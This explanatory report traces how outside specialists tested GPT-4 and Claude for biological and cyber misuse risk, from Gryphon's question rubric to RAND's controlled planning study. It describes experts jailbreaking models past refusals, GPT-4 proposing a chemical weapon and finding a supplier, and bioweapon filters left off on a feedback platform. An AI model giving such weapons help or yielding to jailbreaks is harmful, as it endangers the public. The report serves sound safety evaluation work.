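# The outside specialists behind AI developers' early biological and cyber risk tests

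## Why AI developers needed outside specialists

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, including a good deal about biology and computer security. Around 2022, the companies that build them began to ask, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In this field, a "developer" is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

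The developers' own staff were badly placed to judge whether a model's output would help an attacker. A machine-learning engineer can see that a model has produced a fluent page about a virus, but judging whether a person who followed it would make any progress takes threat knowledge, meaning knowledge of how people carry out biological or cyber attacks and where they usually fail. Some of this knowledge is not in print. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that certain steps in making a biological weapon involve knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). If he was right, engineers could not have learned everything they needed by reading. So the developers went to outside specialists, people and organisations with expert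 knowledge of these threats who were not on their staff.

The need for secrecy was another reason to bring in outside specialists. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an account of its first biology project, Anthropic wrote that the information behind a good test is likely to be sensitive, so the work needs trusted partners and strong information security. The company later said it focused on biological weapons early because of the scale of the possible consequences.

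The need for outside specialists was less clear in computer security. Developers employ programmers and need security teams to guard their own systems, so they probably already had some of the knowledge. OpenAI still contracted outside cybersecurity experts to examine GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document it released with the model in March 2023.

### The terms

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. For example, a biologist might pose as an attacker and try to get forbidden advice from a chatbot. The practice comes from the military and computer security, but AI developers use the term more loosely. OpenAI acknowledged this in the GPT-4 document, where red teaming also includes the work of experts who were only testing the limits of what the model could do.

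Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with the best tools available without it, usually the internet. Suppose two students in ten can complete a task with a search engine, and five in ten can with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is then three students in ten. The comparison matters because a model can look alarming even if it only repeats what a search engine would have found. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* used the word in this sense, for the advantage that novices with the company's newest model had over participants without one.

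Catastrophic-risk rules are published policies in which a developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The earliest is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model.

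A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such rules require stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for instance, a model reaches "high" risk in biology if it gives anyone with basic training in the field real help in creating a biological threat. OpenAI committed to not releasing a model that was still rated "high" with its safeguards in place.

Elicitation means using techniques that draw out the most a model can do. For example, a tester might let a model run code and retry a hacking exercise, while a casual user would read only its first answer. Without elicitation, a test can underestimate a model's abilities, because developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and a careless tester can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Anthropic warned of this error in its policy.

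### From GPT-4 to the first rules

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. It engaged more than 50 of them, from fields including education, nuclear risk, biological risk and cybersecurity. The company chose them for their research or professional experience, and it admitted that this favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries and favoured risks already prominent in academia and at AI firms.

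Anthropic's biology project was under way by early 2023. It ran for about six months, and biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on it. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, for those hours. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that December that the firm had started working with model developers in February, which fits these dates. He said its work included red teaming, creating tests that developers could run again, running controlled experiments and developing biosecurity policies.

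The White House then took up the practice. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) counts eight obligations, grouped under safety, security and trust. The most relevant here is the promise of internal and external red teaming for misuse and national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). According to a fact sheet, "independent experts" would do part of the testing.

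The commitments had little force. They were non-binding, were to last only until regulation covered much the same ground, and applied only to models more powerful than the best of the day, a limit that *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, noted at the time. They also started nothing new, since OpenAI had been recruiting outside testers for almost a year and Anthropic wrote that it had argued for the commitments before joining them. Their main effect was to turn a habit of some developers into a public promise by seven companies. The promise was still demanding, because red teaming these risks would require very wide expertise, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented three days later (CNAS, 2023).

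The first catastrophic-risk rules followed within two months, when Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind came third, announcing similar rules on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Its rules set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). On 29 April 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets.

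All three developers have since rewritten their rules. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) by April 2026. OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two thresholds in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions (Google DeepMind, 2025), then added another kind of capability level in April 2026. The early versions are still the best place to see where the knowledge came from.

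When Anthropic's policy took effect, outside experts had been probing OpenAI's models for a year and Gryphon had been working with developers for about seven months. The developers therefore already had specialists' findings when they wrote their thresholds. They could have drawn on those findings, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

Five outside organisations recur in this history:

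- Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, had worked on health, safety and security problems since 2005, by Deloitte's account, for government as well as commercial clients.
- RAND is a non-profit policy research organisation that has done research for the US government since the 1940s.
- SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, works on preventing pandemics and writes biology tests for AI models.
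- Pattern Labs, a security company that now trades as Irregular, builds cyber tests for them.
- ARC Evals was the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and became the independent organisation METR in late 2023. It specialises in what models can do without human supervision, and Anthropic credits it with originating the idea of a responsible scaling policy.

### Four contributions

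The claim that developers' rules contain outside specialists' knowledge of threats conflates four jobs: describing the threat, writing and grading the tests, getting the model to show what it can do, and setting the capability threshold.

A harmless example shows how the jobs in a risk test differ. Suppose a developer worries that its model could teach amateurs to pick locks. A locksmith can describe the threat: who tries it, on which locks, and at what point most of them give up. A college that trains locksmiths can turn this into a set of tasks and mark the answers. An engineer can get the model to do its best on those tasks by switching off its refusals, giving it useful tools and letting it try again when it fails. Someone also has to decide how many more successful burglars would be too many. The locksmith will have an informed opinion, but the decision is about how much risk is acceptable,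 and it falls to whoever is responsible for the model. Under voluntary rules that is the developer, though a regulator could decide instead.

In an appendix to its September 2023 policy, Anthropic set out three steps for each kind of threat. It would first work out which attackers might attempt what, by which methods and with what consequences. It would then define which improvements in a model's abilities would raise that danger past an acceptable level, and finally look for measurable signs of those abilities. For biology, it planned to settle the threats and the abilities in consultation with biosecurity experts, through a written report and a series of workshops, and to develop the tests with outside experts too. It acknowledged disagreement at every step, including over how much extra risk is meaningful. The plan shows that Anthropic expected to need help with more than marking answers,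 but it doesn't establish who supplied what.

Expertise in biology or security helps least with elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. OpenAI found that its subject experts had difficulty using the raw version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it focused its analysis on two more polished versions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a general trade-off in which early versions reveal more about a model's underlying risks but are less helpful and may understate its capabilities. Anthropic paired subject specialists with specialists in language models, and estimated that they would together need to spend over 100 hours on a given area. Its biosecurity experts also had to learn how to get past the model's refusals. When Anthropic advertised for people to join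 its own team in July 2023, it wanted technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it fits a division of labour in which the engineering was done in-house and the biology expertise came from outside.

### Four relations to a developer

People who did any of these jobs could stand in different relations to the developer, and the word "external" hides most of the differences.

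Some of the specialists were employees. In October 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to track cyber, biological and other severe risks. An employee's knowledge of threats counts as the developer's own, even if the employee acquired it in a government laboratory the year before.

A contractor is an outside specialist whom the developer pays for the work. Gryphon was a contractor when it tested Claude, and so were the cybersecurity experts OpenAI hired for GPT-4. The White House's phrase "independent experts" leaves open whether contractors qualify.

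Other outsiders get access to a model from its developer, but someone else pays them. ARC, a non-profit that relied on grants, tested early versions of GPT-4 with OpenAI's cooperation, although it tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources rather than the biological and cyber risks this report covers. The last group is government partners, public bodies that test a model or lend their expertise by agreement with the developer. The UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, has worked in this way, and OpenAI promised in its framework to keep giving governments access to its models for testing.

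Ahmad and colleagues give several reasons for using outsiders, including specialist knowledge and fewer real or perceived conflicts of interest. A paid contractor can know as much about pathogens as a researcher on a charitable grant, but has an interest in keeping the developer as a client. The contractor's work is therefore as good as anyone's for tracing where knowledge came from, but weaker as an independent check on the developer.

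Whether the threat knowledge behind the developers' rules was their own or came from outside may well depend on the job, and on whether the risk was biological or cyber. Anthropic wrote in July 2023 that national security communities already held "a wealth of expertise" for describing threats and building tests, which suggests that the same people could have done the work for governments. But specialists also needed an unreleased model to test, and only the developer could give them access to one.

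## Expert probing of GPT-4 and Claude

Specialists with access to an unreleased model could begin by talking to it and looking for answers that worried them. OpenAI arranged this for GPT-4 between August 2022 and the model's release in March 2023, and Anthropic did so for Claude in the first half of 2023. Both companies collected expert opinions but published very few numbers.

### OpenAI's red team

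Public information about the working conditions of OpenAI's testers comes mostly from the press. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times a month after GPT-4's release. The testers worked over about six months, each spending between 10 and 40 hours with the model, and most of the people she spoke to earned about $100 an hour. If those figures were typical, a tester earned between $1,000 and $4,000, and the 50 or so experts together worked between 500 and 2,000 hours.

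Only part of that time went on biology or computer security. OpenAI named thirteen fields of expertise, including biorisk and cybersecurity. Chemistry and nuclear risk were closely related, but the rest ranged from fairness and disinformation to law, education and healthcare. The company did not say how many testers it had in each field. Murgia's fourteen named interviewees include a Nairobi lawyer, a college English teacher and the co-founder of a video-editing firm, but nobody she describes as a biologist, so the public account of the biology testing is essentially OpenAI's own. An OpenAI employee seems to have led that testing. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that OpenAI credited its research scientist Sarah Shoker with the red teaming on weapons proliferation and national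 security.

Andrew White, a chemist and professor at the University of Rochester with an interest in AI and drug design, told Murgia that he had got GPT-4 to propose a potential chemical weapon. He also connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place that could make the compound. OpenAI described a similar demonstration by an unnamed tester, who started from a harmless medicine and had the model find related chemicals that were for sale.

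It is unclear how far White got. Murgia calls his compound entirely new, but OpenAI wrote that its red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The added tools may explain the difference, or Murgia and OpenAI may mean different things by "new". Murgia does not mention anyone checking whether the compound would have worked.

Connecting the model to tools required knowing which sources a chemist would consult, and a machine-learning engineer might not have thought of them. White, a computational chemist, had skills in both chemistry and machine learning, so he did some of the elicitation himself even though he was an outsider. This was probably unusual. OpenAI wrote in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, and most of the GPT-4 testing seems to have consisted of questions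 and answers.

On weapons more generally, the red teamers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to quickly collect public but hard-to-find information and present it in a form non-experts could follow. OpenAI thought people without scientific training stood to gain the most. The red teamers also found many answers too vague or impractical to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors.

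This was the closest either company's expert probing came to measuring uplift, but it fell well short. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the number of testers or the average time saved, and Gaulkin wrote that nobody had rigorously compared the speed of the two methods. The testers were also experts who knew what to search for and could recognise a wrong answer, so the hours they saved are weak evidence of how much the model would help the novices OpenAI was worried about.

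Without scores, a reader has to rely on the testers' impressions, which can come across differently from one interview to the next. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly on a version without safeguards, and looked at attacks on military computer systems, among other things. She told Gaulkin she "didn't think it was that scary". Two weeks later, Murgia quoted her as saying she had not expected such a detailed how-to. Both remarks can be true, since an answer may be surprisingly detailed and still no better than what attackers already have. But a reader who saw only one interview could easily misjudge how worried she was.

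The contracted cybersecurity experts reached firmer conclusions, probably because they could compare GPT-4 with tools they already knew. The model could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was no better than existing tools for reconnaissance or moving through a network, and it was worse at finding new weaknesses. It could write convincing deceptive emails if the tester supplied background on the target. These findings dated quickly, and by September 2026, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) mentioned in passing an Anthropic model able to find vulnerabilities in most software.

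The testing mainly changed which requests the model would answer. OpenAI used the findings to retrain GPT-4, and Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that its responses became considerably safer while they were working on it. The company trained the released model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI gave less detail about biology and chemistry, but its published examples include a request for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, which the early version answered and the released version refused. OpenAI admitted that many risks remained. Training a model to refuse does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge, and John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that "all bets are off" if a version without the safeguards became public.

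It is hard to trace any of these changes to a particular specialist. Looking back on the project, Ahmad and colleagues cited GPT-4's ability to encode and decode text as their example of a finding that led OpenAI to build further tests. That ability is unrelated to biology and only distantly related to computer security. The testers could influence how the model behaved, but OpenAI had not yet published a capability threshold, so there was no public rule under which their findings would have stopped its release.

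### Gryphon's questions for Claude

Gryphon Scientific spent longer on a narrower subject. It put at least 150 hours into biology, about as much as four of OpenAI's testers would have worked in total if each had worked the maximum hours. The firm also worked more systematically, as Casagrande explained in his Senate statement.

Anthropic asked Gryphon to red-team its models. The firm used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. According to Anthropic, the project began with threat models, which described what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. Accuracy and frequency matter because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information in a row.

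Gryphon's team then wrote a rubric of several dozen questions covering the critical gaps in knowledge at every stage from the idea of a biological attack to its execution. Choosing the questions required knowledge of the threat, since a person who does not know where attackers get stuck cannot tell an important question from one that merely sounds frightening.

The experts put these questions to the model through a secure interface from which Anthropic had removed the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. They still had to "jailbreak" the model, wording their requests to get past its refusals. Its training to refuse was apparently still in place, and the experts must have spent some of the 150 hours getting around it.

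They asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Anthropic was more guarded, reporting that expert-level answers were infrequent in most areas but not all. Casagrande added that experienced scientists could get advice on subjects outside their training, while people with less training could get help with more basic choices and with laboratory procedures that had gone wrong.

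Testers had to repeat questions because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly three times in ten. A tester who asks once has a 70% chance of getting a wrong answer and concluding that the model doesn't know. Asking ten times gives the tester about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one right answer.

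How often the model is right also matters. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a project needs correct answers to six such questions and the user asks each one once. If the model is right three times in ten, the chance of getting all six right is 0.3^6, or less than one in a thousand. If a later model is right nine times in ten, the chance is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Asking again doesn't help a beginner much, because someone with ten different answers can't tell which three are correct. A model that is right at least sometimes on nearly every question therefore knows nearly everything in Gryphon's sense, but it can still be a poor guide for a novice.

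Ten attempts are too few to compare two models. A model that is right 30% of the time will often score anywhere from one to five in ten attempts, and so will one that is right 20% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the first will score close to 3,000 and the second close to 2,000.

This is presumably why Gryphon and the developers ran a much larger test, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. To measure how fast the models were improving, they included versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. These versions were significantly less able to answer. Casagrande inferred that his team had tested the models at an unusual moment. He thought that a year earlier they would probably have judged the risk to be low, and that a year later models that could truly aid misuse might already exist.

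He did not explain how the team simulated the older models, or whether the 10,000 attempts were per question or in total. If they were per question, there were more than 120,000 answers, far too many for a few virologists to mark by hand. Anthropic wrote that the project had developed quantitative evaluations, so software probably did much of the marking. In that case, Gryphon supplied the questions and the standard for a good answer, while Anthropic supplied the models and at least some of the testing software.

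Anthropic then asked Gryphon to describe the most important forms of biological misuse beyond weapons in the narrow sense. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, asking them which scenarios were dangerous and which gaps in knowledge currently stop people from carrying them out. The resulting list included harm to ecosystems, damage to industries that depend on biology, and attempts to get into laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. Anthropic wanted to use the list to train its models not to help with such misuse. The workshops may be the ones that Anthropic's September 2023 policy had promised. If so, part of the threat knowledge that Anthropic relied on came from experts outside Gryphon.

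### A forecast of two to three years

In July 2023, Anthropic published its conclusion that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, and could let that person do things otherwise out of reach. It thought both effects were likely to be small but were growing relatively fast. The company worried that the risk would become real within two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

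The claim that the effects were small was an informed guess, because the project had no way to measure uplift. Nobody in it attempted the same tasks with only a search engine. Anthropic more or less acknowledged this by listing a comparison with search engines among the experiments it wanted to run next. Casagrande was more frank, telling the Senate forum that red teaming could not show whether the models' knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He also said that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison, although RAND had made a first attempt with Gryphon's help.

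The claim about growth had better support, because older and newer versions answered the same questions in the 10,000-attempt test. But the test showed only that the models had become better at answering questions. It could not show whether they would keep improving at the same rate, or at what point better answers would endanger the public. Any predicted date for that danger therefore depended on judgements about both.

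Outsiders could not check these findings. Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive, which is reasonable because they would tell an attacker where a chatbot is reliable. It also declined to comment further on the findings for Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Anthropic said it was briefing governments and other developers, and some of them may have examined the evidence closely. Everyone else had only the company's summary and a statement from a contractor it had hired.

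Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised a deeper objection in the same article. She is an associate professor at George Mason University who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She argued that each stage of such work takes different, highly trained people, and that much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they learned it by working in a laboratory and could not simply write it down. Tacit knowledge exists in every field, but she thought it especially important in biology because the raw material is fragile. If she is right, correct written answers cannot show that the person reading them would succeed.

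Casagrande replied in the article that the models were developing extremely fast and knew more science than he had expected, which does not really answer the objection. He came closer in his Senate statement, where he reported that a member of his team, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus, found that the models could give postdoctoral-level advice on common problems in working with it. Knowing what to try when an experiment fails is part of what people mean by tacit knowledge, so some of that knowledge may be in written text after all.

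The person judging the advice already had the skill to use it. A trained virologist can recognise good advice and carry it out, but a question-and-answer session can't show whether a beginner could do either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection therefore still holds for novices until somebody tests them. It is weaker for trained scientists, who already have the manual skill and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field. Casagrande's team had found that the models could help such scientists too.

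The years Anthropic named have now passed, so its forecast can be compared with what developers later reported. In 2025 Anthropic ran a small controlled study in which its newest model gave novices some uplift. Even the best plan from a participant who used the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and the experts who red-teamed the model disagreed about how much it had improved. In May the company introduced extra security measures for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its next generation of models to raise the risk significantly, even from people with no scientific background. The following month OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having "high" capability in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model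 raises bioterror risk* (2025).

By August 2026, Anthropic held that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but judged that they fell short of its revised threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about the company's latest risk report. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an account of real misuse of its models since the previous December. According to WDBO (2026), the cases included unnamed people who had tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

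The forecast was therefore fairly accurate about what the models could do, though Casagrande probably expected the change too soon. He had told the Senate forum that, unless developers prevented it, the next year's models would make few enough errors to support a complicated scientific plan. More than a year later, Anthropic was still finding critical mistakes in the best plan. The forecast is almost impossible to score on actual harm. Anthropic had said that the risk would become real "if unmitigated", and developers then added safeguards, so the lack of a known attack doesn't count against it. The later reports are also the companies' assessments of their own models, and it would be better if some came from people without a commercial interest in the results.

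### Pay, secrecy and access

Readers of this kind of evidence have to trust the people who produced it, so the terms those people worked under matter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms the company now offers. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either in money or in free use of its models, and some decline it. No payment depends on the results.

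That last rule removes the crudest conflict of interest, but a contractor still has an interest in keeping its client, and Gryphon's first job for Anthropic did lead to another. Casagrande doesn't seem to have been flattering a client when he told the Senate forum that he was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could already do, though alarm about biological risks could also benefit a biosecurity consultancy. There is still a good argument for paying testers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red teamers have to think like attackers and read harmful material, which can harm them psychologically, and they count fair compensation among the protections that testers need.

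Control over publication probably distorts the public record more than pay does. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they want to publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract excerpts it released with the post define confidential information to include the assessor's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the contract. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Several assessors have published reports under these arrangements, so OpenAI does approve some publications. But when an assessor publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether there was nothing to report, whether the findings would have helped an attacker, or whether the company objected.

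These excerpts date from 2025, and the GPT-4 testers may have signed something different. The testers spoke quite freely to reporters about their impressions, including critical ones, but none of those Gaulkin contacted disclosed details of the tests.

The developer also has a large say in what the testers look at. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results. The outside experts then narrow or widen the choice. This is sensible, but it means that finding a danger nobody at the company has thought of depends on a tester going beyond the brief. OpenAI often gives its testers open-ended instructions for exploratory work, which makes such a discovery more likely.

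The outside experts who tested GPT-4 had early versions and some with partly finished safeguards, while OpenAI's staff tested the final version in March 2023. Findings from an early version may no longer apply once the developer has improved it. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers about their safety practices, that outside assessors had tested both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release.

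The most useful version of a model for biological testing is one that answers any request, harmful or not, because specialists don't have to spend hours on jailbreaks. OpenAI specially trains such versions and calls them "helpful-only" models. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave one to a panel of specialists, who worked through biological scenarios they had devised. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The method builds on Gryphon's, with better access and a scoring sheet, but the experts still had to estimate what a novice could do.

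A model that refuses nothing is dangerous in the wrong hands, so someone has to vet its users. A developer can vet a small team of virologists fairly easily by looking up their careers, but vetting a large workforce is much harder, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed.

According to The Next Web, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even attackers in the lower of Anthropic's categories. The same setting turned off both the filters and the logging.

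Most of these workers were not threat specialists, and they were not there to test whether Claude could help build a weapon. The incident therefore bears on the safety of giving out such access, not on the quality of the evidence that people like Gryphon's staff produced. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model search the conversations for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming exercises accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found a handful of conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

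The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It also admitted in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

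## Controlled experiments with and without a model

Gryphon's work with Claude could not measure uplift, because nobody attempted the same tasks without a model. In a controlled uplift study, which can measure it, researchers give similar people the same task and let only some of them use a model, while the rest have only the internet. If the researchers choose at random who gets the model, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model rather than the people.

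RAND and OpenAI each published a study of this kind in January 2024, and Gryphon helped with both. Neither reported a statistically significant benefit from using a model, but both studies were too small to rule out a benefit large enough to be a concern. People have disagreed about how to interpret the results.

### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three played attackers and wrote a plan for a biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios, each with its own attacker, aims, location and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company.

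Three teams worked on each scenario, for a total of 12 main teams. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND withheld the models' names so that readers would not judge a product by a few examples. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The main teams could therefore work up to 2,880 hours in total, about 19 times as long as Gryphon had spent probing Claude.

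RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Not all the members were specialists in bioterrorism, which was acceptable because RAND wanted to know whether a model could supply the knowledge they lacked.

Eight expert judges scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, meaning whether the attackers could carry the plan out. They used a scale from 1, for a completely unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. The judges scored each plan in advance and then met for two days. The judge with the lowest score explained it first, then the judge with the highest, and after the discussion everyone submitted a final score.

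RAND combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score, using the geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

In the third scenario, the team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The plan's overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean is lower when the scores are uneven, which makes sense here because an attack fails if the biology doesn't work, even with good logistics.

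The eight main teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one, which averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The full averages are below, with p-values for the comparison with the internet-only teams.

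| | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.13 (p = 0.22) | 3.38 (p = 0.37) |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) | 3.38 (p = 0.41) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (p = 0.87) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) | 3.30 (p = 0.64) |

No plan scored close to the range RAND labelled satisfactory. The chat logs and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams fell back on search engines. LLM B answered more freely, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and users had to check its answers. One LLM B team said it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest viability score of the 12. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with testers' impressions of how much a model helps, which made up most of the public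 evidence from GPT-4's red team.

RAND ran three extra teams on the third scenario, all with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND added the third after the main teams struggled to get useful help, and filled it with people who were good at getting round a model's refusals. This team scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but its members took little of their plan from the model. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to diligent reading of the academic literature. Only four judges marked the plan, and its score is probably somewhat too high because it did not go through the two-day meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

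Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That weakens the main comparison, because with only four teams in a group, one unusual team can change the average more than a model would. For example, the internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and received the lowest biology score of the four internet-only teams.

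The 12 main teams had 36 members in total, but each team wrote one plan, so RAND had only 12 results to compare. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point in viability. Judging by their other published figures, this was the smallest observed gap that would have counted as statistically significant. If a model truly raised viability by one point, the observed gap would still have fallen below that threshold about half the time by chance.

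Mouton and colleagues thought they would need a sample ten times as large to detect a difference of 0.22 points. But by the usual rule, the sample has to grow with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference about a fifth as large takes around 20 times as many teams. RAND's result is decent evidence that the models of summer 2023, with their refusals in place, did not transform attack planning. It can't exclude a modest improvement, and it provides little evidence about a version that refuses nothing, which RAND did not test.

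### Who staffed RAND's study and who paid

Of the 45 red teamers, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, and none needed a security clearance. Gryphon's staff also helped design and carry out the research. Two of the eight judges were RAND researchers and two came from Gryphon. The others were a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people who worked in biotechnology investment.

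Half the judges thus came from the two organisations whose staff had written the plans. This could have favoured the teams with a model or the teams without one if the judges knew which teams had a model. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether they knew.

RAND paid for the study with gifts from its supporters and its own income. AI laboratories and other industry partners gave it secure access to the models, but its funding statement does not mention any payment from them, so RAND does not appear to have been a contractor.

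Mouton and colleagues did not name the donors, but RAND was receiving large gifts for this kind of work at about that time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a $14 million gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he assigned it to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million. According to a late 2023 press report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, RAND had received over $15 million in AI and biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy that year, and the grants were facing growing scrutiny, including inside RAND.

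None of these documents connects the money to the red-team study. Some of it may well have paid for the study, which fits the money's stated purpose and in which Mouton and colleagues thank Matheny for emphasising research on AI and biological risks.

### Casagrande's earlier account of the result

Casagrande, the head of Gryphon, had already given a different account of the outcome in public. On 6 December 2023, about seven weeks before RAND published, he told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that the difference on the scientific side was not significant. He called the finding preliminary because few teams had taken part.

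RAND's final figures do not support the first of these claims. For both models together, the operational advantage was 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.41. The teams with LLM A had a larger advantage, 0.88 points, but the p-value was still 0.14. If a model made no difference, about one experiment in seven would produce a gap at least that large. The teams with LLM B did slightly worse than the teams without a model.

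Casagrande may have used "significantly" to mean "a lot", but that doesn't fit well with his next clause, where he describes the scientific plans as "not significantly different", and 0.31 points on a nine-point scale is not a lot. He may also have been thinking mainly of LLM A.

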